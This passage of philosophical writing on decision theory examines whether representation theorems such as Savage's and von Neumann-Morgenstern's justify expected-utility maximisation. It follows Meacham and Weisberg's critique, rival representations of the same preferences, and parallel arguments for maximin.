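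Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function, but only if we assume that the agent takes a probability-weighted average. Suppose an agent's preferences over bets on a coin fit this assumption, with a probability P of ½ for heads and ½ for tails. Now let b(s) = P(s)² be another measure of how strongly the agent believes in a state. It gives heads and tails ¼ each, so the values don't add up to 1 and b isn't a probability function. But if the agent scores an act f by

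Σ √b(s) · u(f(s)),

every act gets the same score as before. We can thus describe the same preferences as those of someone whose beliefs aren't probabilities and who doesn't maximise expected utility. The axioms concern only preferences, so they can't tell us which description is true.

The philosopher David Christensen tried to connect beliefs and preferences with the norm that if you are more confident of one event than another, you should prefer to stake a prize on the first. This rules out some mismatches between belief and preference, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that it doesn't require degrees of belief to be probabilities. Squaring probabilities preserves their order, so an agent whose degrees of belief are the squares of probabilities satisfies the norm too.

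Lyle Zynda discussed such rivals in 2000 and drew a different conclusion. As Meacham and Weisberg explain, he held that only what all the representations share is real. All the representations rank events in the same order, so the agent really thinks one event more likely than another, but there is no fact about whether it thinks the event twice as likely. We can then keep a weaker norm about which events we think more likely. For example, if you think A more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, you should think "A or C" more likely than "B or C".

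Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. We could no longer say that someone thinks A *much* more likely than B, or that one person is more confident than another. You would bet without hesitating on 2 + 2 = 4 over George W. Bush being an alien, but you might have to think about whether to bet on Bush or Dick Cheney being one. How far apart your degrees of belief are in each case helps explain why you might hesitate only over the second choice.

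Another kind of rival description still averages utilities, but changes the probabilities and utilities together. Suppose a farmer is equally willing to bet on a drought and on a wet year. She may think they are equally likely. Or she may give a drought a probability of only ¼ but value an extra dollar three times as much in a drought, which makes the two bets equally good to her because ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1. The standard theorems lead to the first description because they use a utility function in which an outcome's value doesn't depend on the state, but her bets alone can't show that this description is correct.

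### A norm about preferences alone

A defender of the argument can reply that the norm was only meant to be about preferences, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities needn't measure enjoyment. On this reading, an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences have an expected-utility representation, so the conclusion follows directly from the premises.

Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem is then irrelevant, because the conclusion is only that preferences should satisfy the axioms, which we assumed at the start. They are right that the theorem can't make the norm more credible than the axioms, but it does show what we commit to by accepting them. Someone who finds independence obvious in a simple case may not expect that, with the other axioms, one answer about Bangkok will determine how they must rank every lottery over three cities. If they find the consequences unacceptable,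 they can reject an axiom.

This way of using the theorem fits Meacham and Weisberg's proposal to defend norms of choice as we defend norms in ethics. We would weigh the considerations on each side and check the results against our considered judgements about cases. The experiments on reflection are relevant because they record such judgements, including those of people with no theory to defend.

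We can't criticise Jones for pouring away his whisky using only a norm about preferences. We also need a norm that connects what he chooses with what he wants, and the axioms don't include one.

### The same argument for maximin

We can give an argument of the same form for maximin. Milnor proved that an agent who satisfies his six axioms ranks acts by their worst payoffs. If rationality requires someone who knows nothing about the probabilities to satisfy those axioms, that person should follow the worst-state rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem supports a similar argument for the worst-prior rule.

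These arguments are as valid as the one for expected utility. But a worst-state agent violates Savage's sure-thing principle, so Savage's postulates and Milnor's axioms can't both be requirements for an agent choosing between acts without knowing the probabilities. We can't decide from the theorems alone which list to reject. We have to compare the axioms, for example by asking whether the sure-thing principle is more plausible than the combination of convexity, symmetry and deletion of repeated states.

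A maximin agent's preferences can also be represented in more than one way. With the three-colour urn, someone who follows Ellsberg's rule can rank every bet exactly as a worst-prior agent with a narrower range of estimates does. The first person has a best estimate and some doubts about it, while the second may have no best estimate. Because they have the same preferences, Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem assigns both the same set of priors.

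Someone who looks only at worst outcomes can also make the same choices as a very risk-averse expected-utility maximiser, as long as they compare finitely many lotteries and none of them tie.
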